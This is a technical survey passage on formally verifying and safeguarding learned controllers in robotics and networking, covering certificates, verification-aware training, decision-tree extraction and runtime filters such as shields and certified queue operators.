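Ordinary training did not reliably produce safe controllers. The researchers simulated controllers of several sizes from 4,000 random starting points, and all but the smallest docked in at least 99 per cent of runs. A controller with two layers of 32 neurons kept to the speed limit in only 5 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent for one with two layers of 64 and 92 per cent for one with two layers of 200. The controllers that docked reliably needed 50 or more steps on average.

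The earlier methods would be hard to apply here. The controller that Mandal and colleagues chose for verification has 40 neurons, so bounded model checking over 50 steps would involve a network of 2,000 neurons. The spacecraft often approaches in a spiral, which makes it hard to find a simple invariant or a small k for induction.

The team trained the controller together with a second neural network of 60 neurons, which served as V. They used Marabou to look for states that broke the conditions, added those states to the training data, and repeated the process until Marabou found none. The proof therefore applies to a controller trained to meet the conditions, rather than to an existing one left unchanged.

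Whether this worked depended on the size of the starting area. The researchers made five attempts of up to 12 hours for each area. The standard method succeeded once, for a square 2 metres wide. An improved version fixes the values of V in goal and unsafe states in advance, so that the third condition holds automatically. It succeeded in two of the five attempts for a square 6 metres wide and in none for 8 metres.

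To cover a larger area, they chained several certificates together. Each controller brings the spacecraft into the area that the next one can handle, and a simple rule switches between them. A chain of five covered a square 22 metres wide. The fastest attempt took about 5.7 hours of computation, which is a lot for a system with four state variables and known equations of motion.

By 2026 the verifiers had improved, but the conditions were still awkward to check. Li and colleagues explain that alpha-beta-CROWN works on boxes, in which each variable has its own range, while the region where a Lyapunov function V is valid usually has a curved edge. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box is therefore likely to fail even if a valid certificate exists. They instead use the tool to verify that every state x in the box meets at least one of two conditions: V(x) is at least some limit ρ, or V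 decreases as required and the next state is still in the box. States that meet only the first condition lie outside the certified region.

Near the resting point, V and its decrease both approach zero, and even good bounds can't always separate them, so the tool needs a small tolerance there. For systems that change continuously, Li and colleagues leave out a small area around the resting point, so the proof shows that the system enters this area and stays there, but not that it comes to rest.

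A certificate proof requires the function g, or at least bounds on its output. A spacecraft engineer can get g from orbital mechanics. For a sender on the Internet, g depends on the link's capacity and buffer size and on what the other senders are doing, all of which are unknown to the sender and can change while it transmits.

### How much of the difficulty comes from learning?

Replacing the neural network with a few lines of readable rules would shorten the verifier's formula, but the loop through the link would remain. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) addresses this loop. Its tool, CCAC, combines a hand-written congestion control algorithm with a model of a network path, then uses an SMT solver to search runs of limited length for one that violates a performance claim. According to the notes accompanying the code, the formulas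 belong to a decidable logic, so the answer "unknown" always means that the solver ran out of time.

Unlike whiRL's model of Aurora, CCAC's model connects what the sender does to what it observes. It also includes two irregularities of real paths, acknowledgements that arrive in bunches and delay that varies because of wireless links or operating system scheduling. The solver can choose the timing of both within the model's limits, so a proof covers the worst timing as well as the typical one.

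The team modelled three algorithms: AIMD, BBR and Copa. AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease) is the classic scheme, which raises the rate steadily and cuts it by a fixed proportion after a loss. BBR and Copa are newer and are designed to use the whole link without building up long queues. In a summary of his research, Arun reports that CCAC found previously unknown and practically relevant performance problems in several algorithms, including AIMD and the widely deployed BBR. He also describes its positive results as the first proofs of congestion control performance in a model with such irregularities.

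The most drastic finding is that CCAC's path model allows runs in which Copa uses an arbitrarily small share of the link's capacity. *Towards provably performant congestion control*, a presentation by Agarwal, Seshan and colleagues (2024), summarizes this result and also lists failures that other researchers had found without a verifier. For example, CUBIC could reach only 2 per cent of a link's capacity with a buffer of 9 kilobytes.

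People designed all these algorithms and could read every line, yet they missed the faults. So the fact that Aurora slows down on an idle link is not evidence that learned controllers are uniquely unpredictable. The neural network does make verification harder, though, because each step of a run adds another copy of all its ReLUs. whiRL's proofs about Aurora include the neural network but almost nothing about the link, while CCAC's include the link but no neural network.

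Some guarantees may be impossible for both learned and hand-designed controllers. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, by Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, studies algorithms such as BBR and Copa, which aim for high throughput with short queues and settle into a narrow range of delay on a steady link. It proves that current methods of designing such algorithms can't always prevent starvation, an extreme form of unfairness between senders that share a link. A neural controller that settles in the same way might well have the same weakness, and no verifier could then prove it fair on every path.

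## Can a policy be trained or rewritten so that it can be verified?

An engineer who can't prove a property of an existing controller may be free to change the controller. The engineer can train the neural network with the proof in mind, convert it into rules that are easier to check, or use learning only for jobs in which a mistake can waste time or memory but can't cause a wrong answer.

### Building the property into the network

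The simplest change is to use a smaller network, which left Zangooei and colleagues' solvers with fewer undecided queries about Pensieve. An engineer can also restrict the weights so that a property holds automatically. If the weights along every path from an input to the output multiply to zero or less, raising that input can never raise the output, because a ReLU never reverses the direction of a change. Training under this restriction always produces a monotone network, so nobody has to run a verifier to confirm it.

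The restriction also excludes some monotone policies. In the earlier two-neuron controller, the rate change y never increases as the queue fills. Its slope is 0 at first, then −1, then −0.5. A restricted network with one hidden layer can't compute this function, because in such a network a slope that starts at 0 can only become steeper. A second hidden layer removes this obstacle but makes the network larger.

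*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does not constrain the weights but checks the slopes. Ouroboros computes a lower and an upper bound on the slope over a range of inputs. If the upper bound is zero or less, the output never rises in that range. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, the tool halves the range and tries again.

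### Counterexamples as training data

When a network fails verification, the Ouroboros tool labels each counterexample with the correct output, adds it to the training data and trains again. It repeats this until the verifier finds no violation.

The basic loop is slow because each counterexample shows only one way the network can fail. Ouroboros therefore collects several counterexamples from different parts of the input space and samples more points around them. It also tests each new network on earlier counterexamples and rejects any that fail without running a full verification. These changes made the loop 2.8 times faster on average.

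Wei and colleagues tried it on five components of computer systems. The table shows four of them, and the fifth, a database index, appears later.

| Component | Required property | Ordinary training | Ouroboros | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory manager, predicts how long data will be needed | at most one lifetime class off | 5 s | 25 s | 86.0% | 87.6% |
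| Query-size estimator | a narrower query never gets a larger estimate | 19 s | 43 s | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Storage latency predictor | a longer queue never gets a faster prediction | 3 s | 47 s | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Bloom filter, tests membership of a set | at most 2.5% false positives | 1 s | 474 s | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The verified networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones on test data. On a second data set built from the specifications, the ordinary networks got only 1.6 to 23.2 per cent right, while the verified versions of the first three scored 100 per cent. The verified Bloom filter, whose specification tolerates some errors, scored 78.6 per cent.

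These cases are easier than a network controller. The neural networks have 2 to 13 inputs, their predictions don't affect their later inputs in the model the verifier checks, and the correct answer is usually known. A counterexample from Aurora shows that it should have lowered its rate under heavy loss, but not by how much. When the correct answer is unknown, Ouroboros can penalize the neural network by the size of the violation. If the output should be below 10 and is 20, the penalty is 10.

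### Putting the verifier's bounds into the reward

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) use a similar penalty in *C3*, later renamed *Canopy*, to train congestion controllers with rewards instead of correct answers.

They started from Orca, a controller in which TCP CUBIC makes fine adjustments and a neural network corrects it from time to time. CUBIC proposes a congestion window, which is the number of packets that may be in transit at once. The neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies the proposed window by 2²ᵃ, so the final window can be anywhere from a quarter of CUBIC's proposal to four times it.

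Orca's neural network sometimes adjusts CUBIC's window badly. In one test, delay was low and CUBIC calculated a window of more than 100 packets, but the neural network kept reducing it to fewer than 50. Random errors of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay could also leave much of the link idle.

Yang and colleagues wanted the controller to have two properties. The performance property requires that the window not grow after several steps of high delay or shrink after several steps of low delay. On a scale from 0 to 1, "high" means at least 0.75 and "low" at most 0.25. The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay not change the window by more than 1 per cent.

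At each training step, the verifier divides the relevant range of delays into five slices and uses interval arithmetic to bound the new window for each slice. Suppose the last window was 100 packets, CUBIC now proposes 80, and a lies between 0.1 and 0.3 for some slice of low delays. The new window is then between 92 and 121 packets, so the change lies between −8 and +21. About 72 per cent of that interval satisfies the rule against shrinking, and the verifier's score for the slice is 0.72. A slice scores 1 if the whole interval is acceptable and 0 if none of it is. The controller's total reward is

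0.75 × Orca's reward + 0.25 × verifier's score.

The learner would get little information from a pass-or-fail score, because nearly every early attempt fails. The graded score helps once part of the interval is acceptable, but it stays at zero when the entire interval is wrong, whether the window shrinks by 1 packet or by 50.

The team tested the result on 22 patterns of changing link capacity, four of them from real networks. At every step, they computed a certificate with 50 slices.

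| Measure | Orca | Canopy |
|---|---|---|
| Slices certified, high delay | 24–44% | 54–69% |
| Slices certified, low delay | 14–43% | 67–75% |
| Steps with every slice certified, robustness | under 5% | 44–70% |

Canopy also satisfied each half of the performance property on every slice in 50 to 71 per cent of steps, depending on the delay case and the type of trace.

This is a large improvement on Orca, but it doesn't prove the property for the whole policy. At roughly a third to a half of the steps, at least one slice remained uncertified, though some of those failures may come from loose bounds rather than bad decisions. The successful certificates let the delay vary but hold throughput, loss and the other observations at the values just measured, so they cover only the situations that arose in the tests.

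As ordinary training raised Orca's reward, the verifier's score fell, so longer training would not have produced the property by chance. Adding the verifier's score to the training reward kept that score high without a large loss of the original reward.

Whether training for verifiability reduces performance depends on the link. With small buffers, Canopy used 0.1 to 5 per cent more of the capacity than Orca and lost 18 to 30 per cent fewer packets. With large buffers, its 95th-percentile queueing delay was 29 to 78 per cent lower, but it used 7.5 per cent less of the capacity on links whose capacity varied a lot. Adding noise to the measured delay reduced Orca's use of the link by up to 18 per cent, while the version trained for robustness lost at most 2 per cent.

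Raising the weight of the verifier's score from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced delay by a further 42 per cent and link use by 10.1 per cent. That trade-off might suit an operator who carries video calls but not one who mainly transfers large files. Training also slowed from 29.6 to 6.2 rounds per second, because the verifier had to process every slice for both halves of the property.

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that training with a penalty based on bounds isn't always better than training on counterexamples. When they trained the same database index both ways, the version trained on counterexamples passed verification after 4 hours, while the version trained with the penalty had not passed after 24 hours.

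### Training with whole runs in view

Canopy's properties concern single decisions. Yang and colleagues leave properties of sequences of decisions to future work because those would require a model of the link. In robotics, where the equations of motion are known, researchers have trained controllers to satisfy properties of whole runs.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains a vehicle's control policy to be verifiable, using no reward from simulated driving. At each training step, a bound-propagation tool computes regions containing every position the vehicle could reach over the next 20 or more time steps. The training penalty rises if these regions touch an obstacle, miss the goal or grow large.

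Simulated runs of a simple linear policy avoided both obstacles, but the calculated enclosures were large enough to touch one, so safety was not proved. A neural network with 64 hidden neurons reached the goal in 24 steps with enclosures that stayed clear of both. The team also trained two policies, giving enclosure size more weight in one than in the other. They drove almost identically, but the same quick verifier produced much tighter bounds for one of them, so policies that perform equally well can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify.

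The method also produced an invariant set, because the set computed for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22. That set was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal was 1 unit in each direction. The proof therefore shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside it.

Chaudhury and colleagues warn that penalties only encourage the desired behaviour. The check at the end establishes whether the finished policy satisfies the specification.

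*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) aims for contraction, which means that runs from different starting points approach each other exponentially. It trains the controller together with a second network that defines the distance between two states, which serves as the certificate. A training penalty of zero or less proves contraction throughout a chosen region.

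Much of their work goes into preventing loose bounds. In one of their examples, a quantity must not be positive. When the expression for it is written in the usual way, interval arithmetic places the quantity between −5.75 and 1.5, which is too loose to prove the condition. For the same controller, an equivalent expression that combines related terms earlier gives a range of −5 to 0, which proves it.

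For a quadrotor with ten state variables, the team found a controller, a distance and a verified region in less than ten minutes, excluding compilation time. A direct check would have required examining more than 10³⁰ extreme cases at a time, but a known theorem about matrices reduced this to 1,024. The guarantee applies only while both runs, and the shortest path between them, stay inside the region, which the definition of contraction doesn't by itself ensure.

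An Internet sender has no equations for its link, so either method would need an assumed range of links to train against.

### Rewriting the policy as a decision tree

An engineer can replace a neural network with a decision tree instead of making the network easier to verify. Each branch of the tree tests an input, such as whether the buffer holds less than 8 seconds of video, and each path ends at a leaf that specifies an action. Each leaf covers a box of observations, with a range for every input. The tree is therefore a table of rules that need no priorities because no two of them overlap.

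Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, a method for deriving such a tree from a trained neural network. It works like this:

1. The neural network controls the system for several runs, and VIPER records each state and the action taken.
2. VIPER draws a training set from these records, choosing a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
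3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the training set.
4. The tree now controls the system. VIPER records the states it reaches and labels each one with the action that the neural network would have taken.
5. VIPER adds these records to the old ones and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best.

The fourth step is needed because the tree makes mistakes that can lead to states the neural network never visits. Without examples from those states, the tree would have nothing to guide its recovery.

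The weight in the second step is the difference between the total reward that the neural network predicts and the reward after the worst possible action. Suppose a video player with a nearly empty buffer has an expected reward of 50 points if it continues well and 10 if it makes the worst choice. With a comfortable buffer, the figures might be 50 and 48. The weights are 40 and 2, so VIPER draws the first state 20 times as often. The tree can then use more of its questions for states where the choice of action has a large effect on the reward.

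This keeps the trees small. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the copy can perform than the original, but only for an idealized version of the algorithm. The proof doesn't apply to decision trees because the function that the training minimizes lacks the required shape.

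### What VIPER's trees could prove

The most complete proof concerned a simplified Pong in which one player keeps a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that never lost in testing. The researchers then used an SMT solver to check whether the ball could ever get past the paddle. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

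Reading the tree revealed the faulty decision, and adding one question at the top overrode it, a kind of repair that Aurora's weights don't allow. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also removed the fault. After either change, the solver proved that the player never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed is at least 1. Each check took under 5 seconds.

For full Pong, the team had no equations for the game and checked only robustness, which is how far a state can change before the action changes. The tree has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, and finding the nearest leaf with a different action took under 3 seconds for each of five states. On a neural network trained for the same game, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex also measured the distance less precisely.

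A third task, balancing a pole on a cart, showed that copying a policy also copies its defects. The neural network and its tree both earned perfect scores because the score required only that the pole not fall too far, but neither was stable. The researchers had to extract a new tree from a controller designed with the equations of motion. Using an approximation of those equations, they then proved that the new tree was stable near the upright position. The proof took 3.9 seconds.

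All these systems have few state variables. On a simulated running robot, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and received 4 per cent less reward than the neural network.

Decision trees can become large because each question tests only one input. Suppose a policy should choose the higher bitrate whenever input x is greater than input y, with both between 0 and 1. A single neuron can represent this diagonal boundary, but a tree has to approximate it with steps. With 25 steps and 50 leaves, the tree is wrong on 1 per cent of the square. Reducing the error to 0.1 per cent takes 250 steps and 500 leaves.

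*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that an extracted tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the original policy well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees don't balance size and performance optimally, and proposes searching for the tree directly. A large tree may still be easy for a solver to check, but according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) a person can't work through a deep one to explain its decisions.

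### Trees for networking policies

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a tool that applies VIPER's method to network controllers. Metis also removes branches that add little accuracy until the tree is small enough for an operator to read. The researchers used it to build trees from Pensieve and from AuTO, a neural network that schedules traffic flows. For controllers that plan for the whole network, Metis highlights the decisions that matter most instead of producing a tree.

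The trees performed within 2 per cent of the original neural networks. Meng and colleagues observe that even a 1 per cent difference in viewing quality matters to a company the size of YouTube, so a 2 per cent loss may be too much for some operators. But the trees made decisions up to 27 times faster and used up to 156 times fewer resources. Speed can matter a great deal on a phone, where loading a neural network for bitrate selection added about 10 seconds to page load time.

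The tree can perform about as well as the neural network while making different decisions. Its faithfulness, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network, can be much lower than its performance suggests. If the tree often picks the bitrate next to Pensieve's choice, viewers may hardly notice, but a property proved for one policy may not hold for the other.

Meng and colleagues built Metis to help operators understand, repair and deploy learned policies, not to prove their properties. But an operator could verify the resulting tree with the same solvers that Bastani and colleagues used. Many of the single-decision properties checked on Pensieve would reduce to comparisons between pairs of leaves.

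### Why the tree has to replace the network

A proof about the tree applies to the running system only if the tree makes the decisions. The retrained two-neuron controller from the earlier example raises the rate while the queue is less than 0.55 full. Suppose a tree copies this controller but starts slowing down at 0.54. The two differ only from 0.54 to 0.55, where few sampled states are likely to fall. The tree provably slows down whenever the queue is at least 0.55 full, but the neural network leaves the rate unchanged at exactly 0.55.

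The neural network can also do better than the tree. Bastani and colleagues found that the original network for the simplified Pong handled the case in which the tree missed the ball, but they point out that it might fail in other cases they had no way of finding.

An engineer could extend a proof about the tree to the neural network by showing that their outputs never differ by more than a certain amount. For example, if the tree always lowers the rate by at least 0.05, and the network's output is always within 0.04 of the tree's, then the network always lowers the rate too. But proving that the outputs stay that close requires verifying the network over every input, which the tree was meant to avoid. Checking each leaf of the tree separately may help, since each query then covers only one box of inputs.

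Replacing the network with a tree avoids this problem, though the tree may perform worse. If engineers later retrain the network and extract a new tree, they have to verify it from scratch.

### Learning that can't change the answer

Some networking tasks, such as looking up a packet's rule, have a single correct answer that ordinary code can guarantee, and learning only helps to find it faster. A firewall with thousands of rules can't compare each packet with every rule, so it may use a decision tree that divides the headers into smaller and smaller groups. When a packet reaches a leaf of the tree, the firewall compares it with the few rules that remain and applies the matching rule with the highest priority.

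NeuroCuts uses reinforcement learning to build this tree, with a reward that depends on lookup speed and the tree's memory use. At each node, the learned policy chooses which header field to divide and into how many parts. Ordinary code then gives each part every rule that could match a header in that part.

The two-rule switch from the beginning shows why the policy's choices don't affect how packets are handled. The priority-20 rule drops remote-login traffic to 10.0.1.x, and the priority-10 rule forwards everything to 10.0.x.x. If the policy divides by type of traffic, the remote-login branch gets both rules and the other branch gets only the second. If it divides by source address, every branch gets both rules, and the tree uses more memory without saving any work. In either case, a remote-login packet for 10.0.1.7 matches the drop rule first. Nobody has to verify the neural network,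 and the firewall doesn't need it once the tree is complete.

A program can also use a neural network in each lookup if there is a known limit on the network's error. In Wei and colleagues' database index, the network predicts a key's position in a sorted list, and the program then searches nearby. Their property requires every prediction to be within 1,000 places of the true position, including predictions for keys that aren't in the list. The training data for the smaller of their indexes had 120,000 keys, so a binary search of the whole list takes up to 17 comparisons, while a search of the 2,001 places around a prediction takes up to 11.

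NuevoMatch uses the same idea for packet rules. It groups the rules into sorted lists, so that rules in the same list don't overlap in a chosen field, and trains small neural networks to predict the matching rule's position in a list. Each network has one input and is piecewise linear, so the program can compute its largest error by checking the ends of the linear pieces and the edges of the rules. The lookup searches that far on either side of the prediction, then compares the packet with all the fields of the rule it finds. Rules that overlap too much to fit into a few lists go to a conventional classifier.

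Ouroboros retrains the index until its error is below a limit the user chooses. NuevoMatch can accept whatever error it measures, because a larger error only means a longer search. If the network is off by at most 64 places, the program searches up to 129 places, and if the error is up to 500, it searches up to 1,001 and still finds the right rule.

### Configurations written by a language model

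A language model that writes router configurations can make mistakes that affect packets, but its output is an explicit file, so a tool such as Batfish can check it before anyone installs it. If the check fails, a program can return the error or a counterexample to the model and ask for a correction. This resembles the training loop in Ouroboros, except that it changes the file instead of the model's weights.

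The language model itself doesn't need to be verified. If a file passes a sound check, the property holds within the verifier's model of the network, whether a person, a language model or a random process wrote the file. A less reliable language model takes more attempts and may never produce a file that passes, but it can't make a false property pass the check.

Training or rewriting a policy to pass verification can make it fail properties that nobody checked. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a filter that keeps guests away from the payroll server, and checks only for isolation. A configuration that drops all traffic would pass. Adding a check that staff can still reach the server would rule it out. When the model uses the verifier's feedback to correct an error, the correction could break something else, so the engineer should repeat every check after each correction, not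 only the one that failed.

The engineer's main task is therefore to write the specification. If a language model writes both the configuration and the specification from the same request, the same misunderstanding may appear in both, and the verifier will not detect it.

### What each proof covers

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What has to be repeated after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted weights | the property, for every input to the neural network | nothing, if training keeps the restriction |
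| Ouroboros | the neural network, for the inputs and property in the final check | the final check |
| Canopy | single decisions in recorded situations, with the delay left free | the certificate at every step |
| VIPER followed by a solver | the tree, if it replaces the neural network | extraction and proof |
| NeuroCuts | every lookup in the finished tree | construction of the tree |
| NuevoMatch | every lookup | calculation of the largest error |
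| Language model and configuration verifier | the file that passed, for the properties checked | all checks on each new file |

The guarantees for packet lookup are the strongest, because they cover every output and can be maintained after retraining with little extra work. They depend on the program being able to confirm that it has found the highest-priority rule for a packet. Congestion control doesn't allow this check, because no table contains the right sending rate for Aurora to choose. A program can still keep the rate within limits that an engineer has set.

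## What can a runtime filter guarantee when the policy is unverified?

A runtime filter sits between the policy and the system, and it can enforce a limit on the system's actions whatever the policy outputs. For example, a few lines of code can keep a sender controlled by Aurora's neural network at or below 10 megabits per second by replacing any higher rate with 10. A proof of this limit only has to cover the rate that the sender actually uses, so an engineer doesn't have to understand the neural network.

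A filter can easily enforce a fixed limit on an action because it only has to check the action itself. To keep a queue from overflowing, the filter also has to predict how the queue will respond, and whether an action that is harmless now will make an overflow unavoidable later.

### Blocking, switching and planning ahead

Suppose a queue has room for 4 units and currently holds 2. The link removes at least 2 units per step. The sender transmits 4 units per step, and at each step it can raise that rate by one, keep it or lower it by one.

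- If it raises the rate to 5, the queue grows to 2 + 5 − 2 = 5 and overflows.
- If it keeps the rate at 4, the queue grows to 4, which still fits. But the sender can't go below 3 at the next step, so the queue may then reach 5.
- If it lowers the rate to 3, the queue grows to 3. The sender can then drop to 2, and the queue stops growing.

A shield is a runtime filter that uses a precomputed set of safe actions for every state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used shields to protect a system both while a policy is learning and afterwards. The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, it does not change safe choices.

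*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how software computes a shield by treating control as a game against the environment. The software first marks the unsafe states, such as an overflowing queue. It then marks every state in which, whatever the policy does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. In the unmarked states, the policy may take any action that keeps the system in an unmarked state however the environment responds.

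Shielding is limited by the size of the environment model, not the size of the neural network, because the shield doesn't depend on the network's internals. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, and engineers can often leave out details that don't affect safety. But a model with just 20 measurements, each with ten levels, has 10²⁰ states.

Some shields accept a small risk instead of ruling out every failure. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which one action fails with probability 0.1, and the acceptable risk over four steps is also 0.1. If the shield calculates the risk of each action as if the policy will behave safely from then on, it permits the risky action at every step. A policy that takes it four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. To keep the total within the limit, the shield has to keep track of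 the risks the policy has already taken.

The Simplex design uses a trusted backup controller instead of a table of safe actions. A decision module monitors the system and hands control to the backup before the unverified controller can cause a violation. In the example, the backup could lower the rate by one per step until it reaches 2. The module must switch to the backup as soon as the policy proposes to keep the rate at 4, because one step later the backup could no longer prevent an overflow.

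Engineers normally have to prove that both the backup controller and the decision module are correct. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes this requirement for the backup by checking its behaviour while the system runs, so the backup can also be too complicated to verify in advance.

At every step, a predictive safety filter looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, breaks no limit, and ends in a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. It carries out the first action and then plans again. In the example, no acceptable plan starts with a rate of 4, so the filter chooses 3, followed by 2 for as long as necessary. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one.

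| Method | Work during operation | What engineers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | looks up the permitted actions | a model small enough to analyse completely, and the unsafe states |
| Simplex | tests whether the backup could still take over | a model, a backup and a switching test |
| Predictive safety filter | plans several steps ahead | a model, a set of safe final states and enough computing time |

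All three guarantees depend on the model. If the link in the example removes only 1 unit per step, the queue overflows after two steps even though the filter slows the sender as fast as it can.

### A filter for packet queues

*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026, preprint) applies the idea to the queues in switches and gateways. The filter is software called a "certified operator". At each clock tick, a policy proposes how much traffic to send from each queue and how much to drop. The policy can be a neural network, a hand-written rule or an agent based on a language model.

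Let q be the backlog in a queue, A the most traffic that can arrive during the next tick, and s the amount removed. The backlog afterwards is at most q + A − s, or zero if that is negative. To keep it at or below a cap Q, the filter requires

s ≥ q + A − Q.

With q = 80, A = 30 and Q = 100, at least 10 units must be removed. If the policy proposes removing 25, the filter allows it. If the policy proposes removing only 5, the filter raises the amount to 10.

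When several queues share a link, the filter chooses the permitted combination closest to the policy's proposal. Suppose the link can send 20 units and must send at least 10 from the first queue and 4 from the second. If the policy proposes sending 2 from the first and 18 from the second, the filter sends 10 from each.

A real scheduler may deliver less than the filter requests, because it sends whole packets and has to serve other traffic too. If it guarantees only 80 per cent of the request, and nothing may be dropped, the filter has to request 10/0.8 = 12.5 units to be sure of getting 10.

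Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. If the link can send only 8 units and nothing may be dropped, the filter reports that the constraints are infeasible and runs a fallback that relaxes the requirement and penalizes the shortfall. If the penalty is high enough and the scheduler delivers everything requested, the fallback sends all 8 units and records a shortfall of 2, so the queue may reach 102. As printed, the fallback's equations omit the limit on dropping, so an engineer who forbids drops would have to add it.

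Dropped packets count as removed work. If the engineer allows up to 3 units of drops, the same link can meet the requirement by sending 8 units and dropping 2. The filter penalizes drops, but if engineers cap the backlog without limiting drops, it can still discard a great deal of traffic. Engineers can also set minimum service for protected types of traffic and maximum service for suspicious ones. In one simulation, a poor policy starved delay-sensitive traffic while bulk transfers did well, and a guaranteed minimum share prevented this.

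The cap also allows a queue to stay almost full forever. Bilal and colleagues therefore add a rule that any queue above a chosen threshold must lose at least A plus a margin. With a threshold of 70 and a margin of 5, the queue of 80 must lose at least 35 units instead of 10. They prove that this rule keeps the long-run average backlog finite.

### When a condition fails

The safety theorem covers a tick only if the queue starts within its cap and all the conditions in this table hold.

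| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Some action meets all the constraints | the filter reports infeasibility, runs the fallback and records the shortfall |
| The filter has bounds on arrivals and backlog | it reports which bound is missing, then holds a safe action or uses the fallback |
| Arrivals stay within their bound | it records a breach, and the guarantee lapses for that tick |
| The backlog is no larger than its bound | no separate warning |
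| The scheduler delivers at least the assumed share | no separate warning, though the experiments log the share delivered |

A breach is visible only after the traffic has arrived. If 45 units arrive instead of 30 and the filter has removed 10, the backlog is already 115. The last two conditions are more troublesome because the filter can keep reporting "certified" after they fail.

Bilal and colleagues suggest estimating the scheduler's share from a low percentile of past measurements, minus a margin, but never using a value below a configured minimum. That minimum can make the estimate too high. If the scheduler delivers only 60 per cent of what is requested and the minimum is 70, the filter requests 14.3 units and gets 8.6, which is less than the 10 needed.

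Arrival bounds estimated from past traffic have a similar weakness, since the next burst may be larger than any so far. The best remedy is to enforce the bound with a device that limits each customer to an agreed rate and burst size. The bound then holds as long as the device works. Raising an estimated bound also makes a breach less likely, but the filter must reserve capacity for traffic that may never come.

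Measurements also arrive late. If a reading from two ticks ago showed a backlog of 60 units, and since then at most 30 units have arrived per tick and the scheduler has removed at least 20 per tick, the backlog is now at most 60 + 60 − 40 = 80. The filter uses this bound in place of the true backlog. Older readings give looser bounds, so the filter has to intervene more often.

Actions can also take effect late, and the printed formula for this case is wrong. It adds the largest possible arrivals during the delay and subtracts all the removals already scheduled. Suppose the queue is empty, up to 30 units can arrive per tick, and removals of 40 and 20 are scheduled for the next two ticks. The formula gives 60 − 60 = 0. But at most 30 units are there to remove in the first tick, so the second may end with 10 in the queue. Updating the bound one tick at a time and never letting it go below zero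 avoids this error. The theorem still holds because it assumes a correct backlog bound, but a filter using the printed formula could certify an action that breaks the cap.

Filters on different devices can work together by exchanging limits on the traffic they send. If one filter limits its device's output to 12 units, the next filter includes those 12 units in its own limit on arrivals. When traffic can loop back, the limits depend on each other, so an extra check is needed to confirm that finite limits exist. Suppose 10 units reach a device from outside and half of what it may send returns to it. The returning traffic x satisfies x = 0.5(10 + x), so x = 10. If all the traffic returned, the equation would be x = 10 + x, which has no finite solution.

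All the experiments were Python simulations, with no real network hardware or Linux packet scheduling. The filter changed little when the policy was reasonable, but when the policy was designed to starve a queue, the filter shortened the longest delays and restored throughput. Certifying an action took 37 microseconds on average with 128 queues and 335 microseconds with 512, compared with a tick of 1 millisecond. These times exclude running the policy and collecting measurements, and the researchers did not record which processor they used.

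Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified the program that turns the configuration into constraints or the solver that picks the action, and they list both among the components that a user has to trust. A bug in either could let an unsafe action through, although there is much less to verify in either than in a policy that may be replaced at any time.

### Checking a certificate during the run

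A barrier certificate can show that a system never becomes unsafe, but checking it for every state may take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks it only around the states that the system could soon reach.

One example is a satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a decision every 100 milliseconds. The certificate is a ReLU network. At each step, a monitor uses the equations of motion and the thrust limits to compute a set containing every position and speed the satellite could reach over the next few seconds, without needing to know the controller. If that set includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate in the nearby linear regions, and a failure triggers a warning or a switch to a backup.

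Checking a certificate completely in advance took 50 seconds for two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, the check had not finished after two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every certificate, even when looking 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead.

The monitor finds more faults when it looks further ahead. For a certificate with 16 layers that the complete check had already refuted, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead, and in 181 when it looked 200 steps ahead. Some warnings may be false alarms, because the satellite might never enter the part of the enclosure where the certificate fails.

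The proof that warnings come in time requires every check to finish before the next observation. Checks take 16 milliseconds on average, which makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks near the certificate's boundary can involve many more regions. A satellite already close to the boundary may also have too little time left for the backup to help.

### Falling back without a proof

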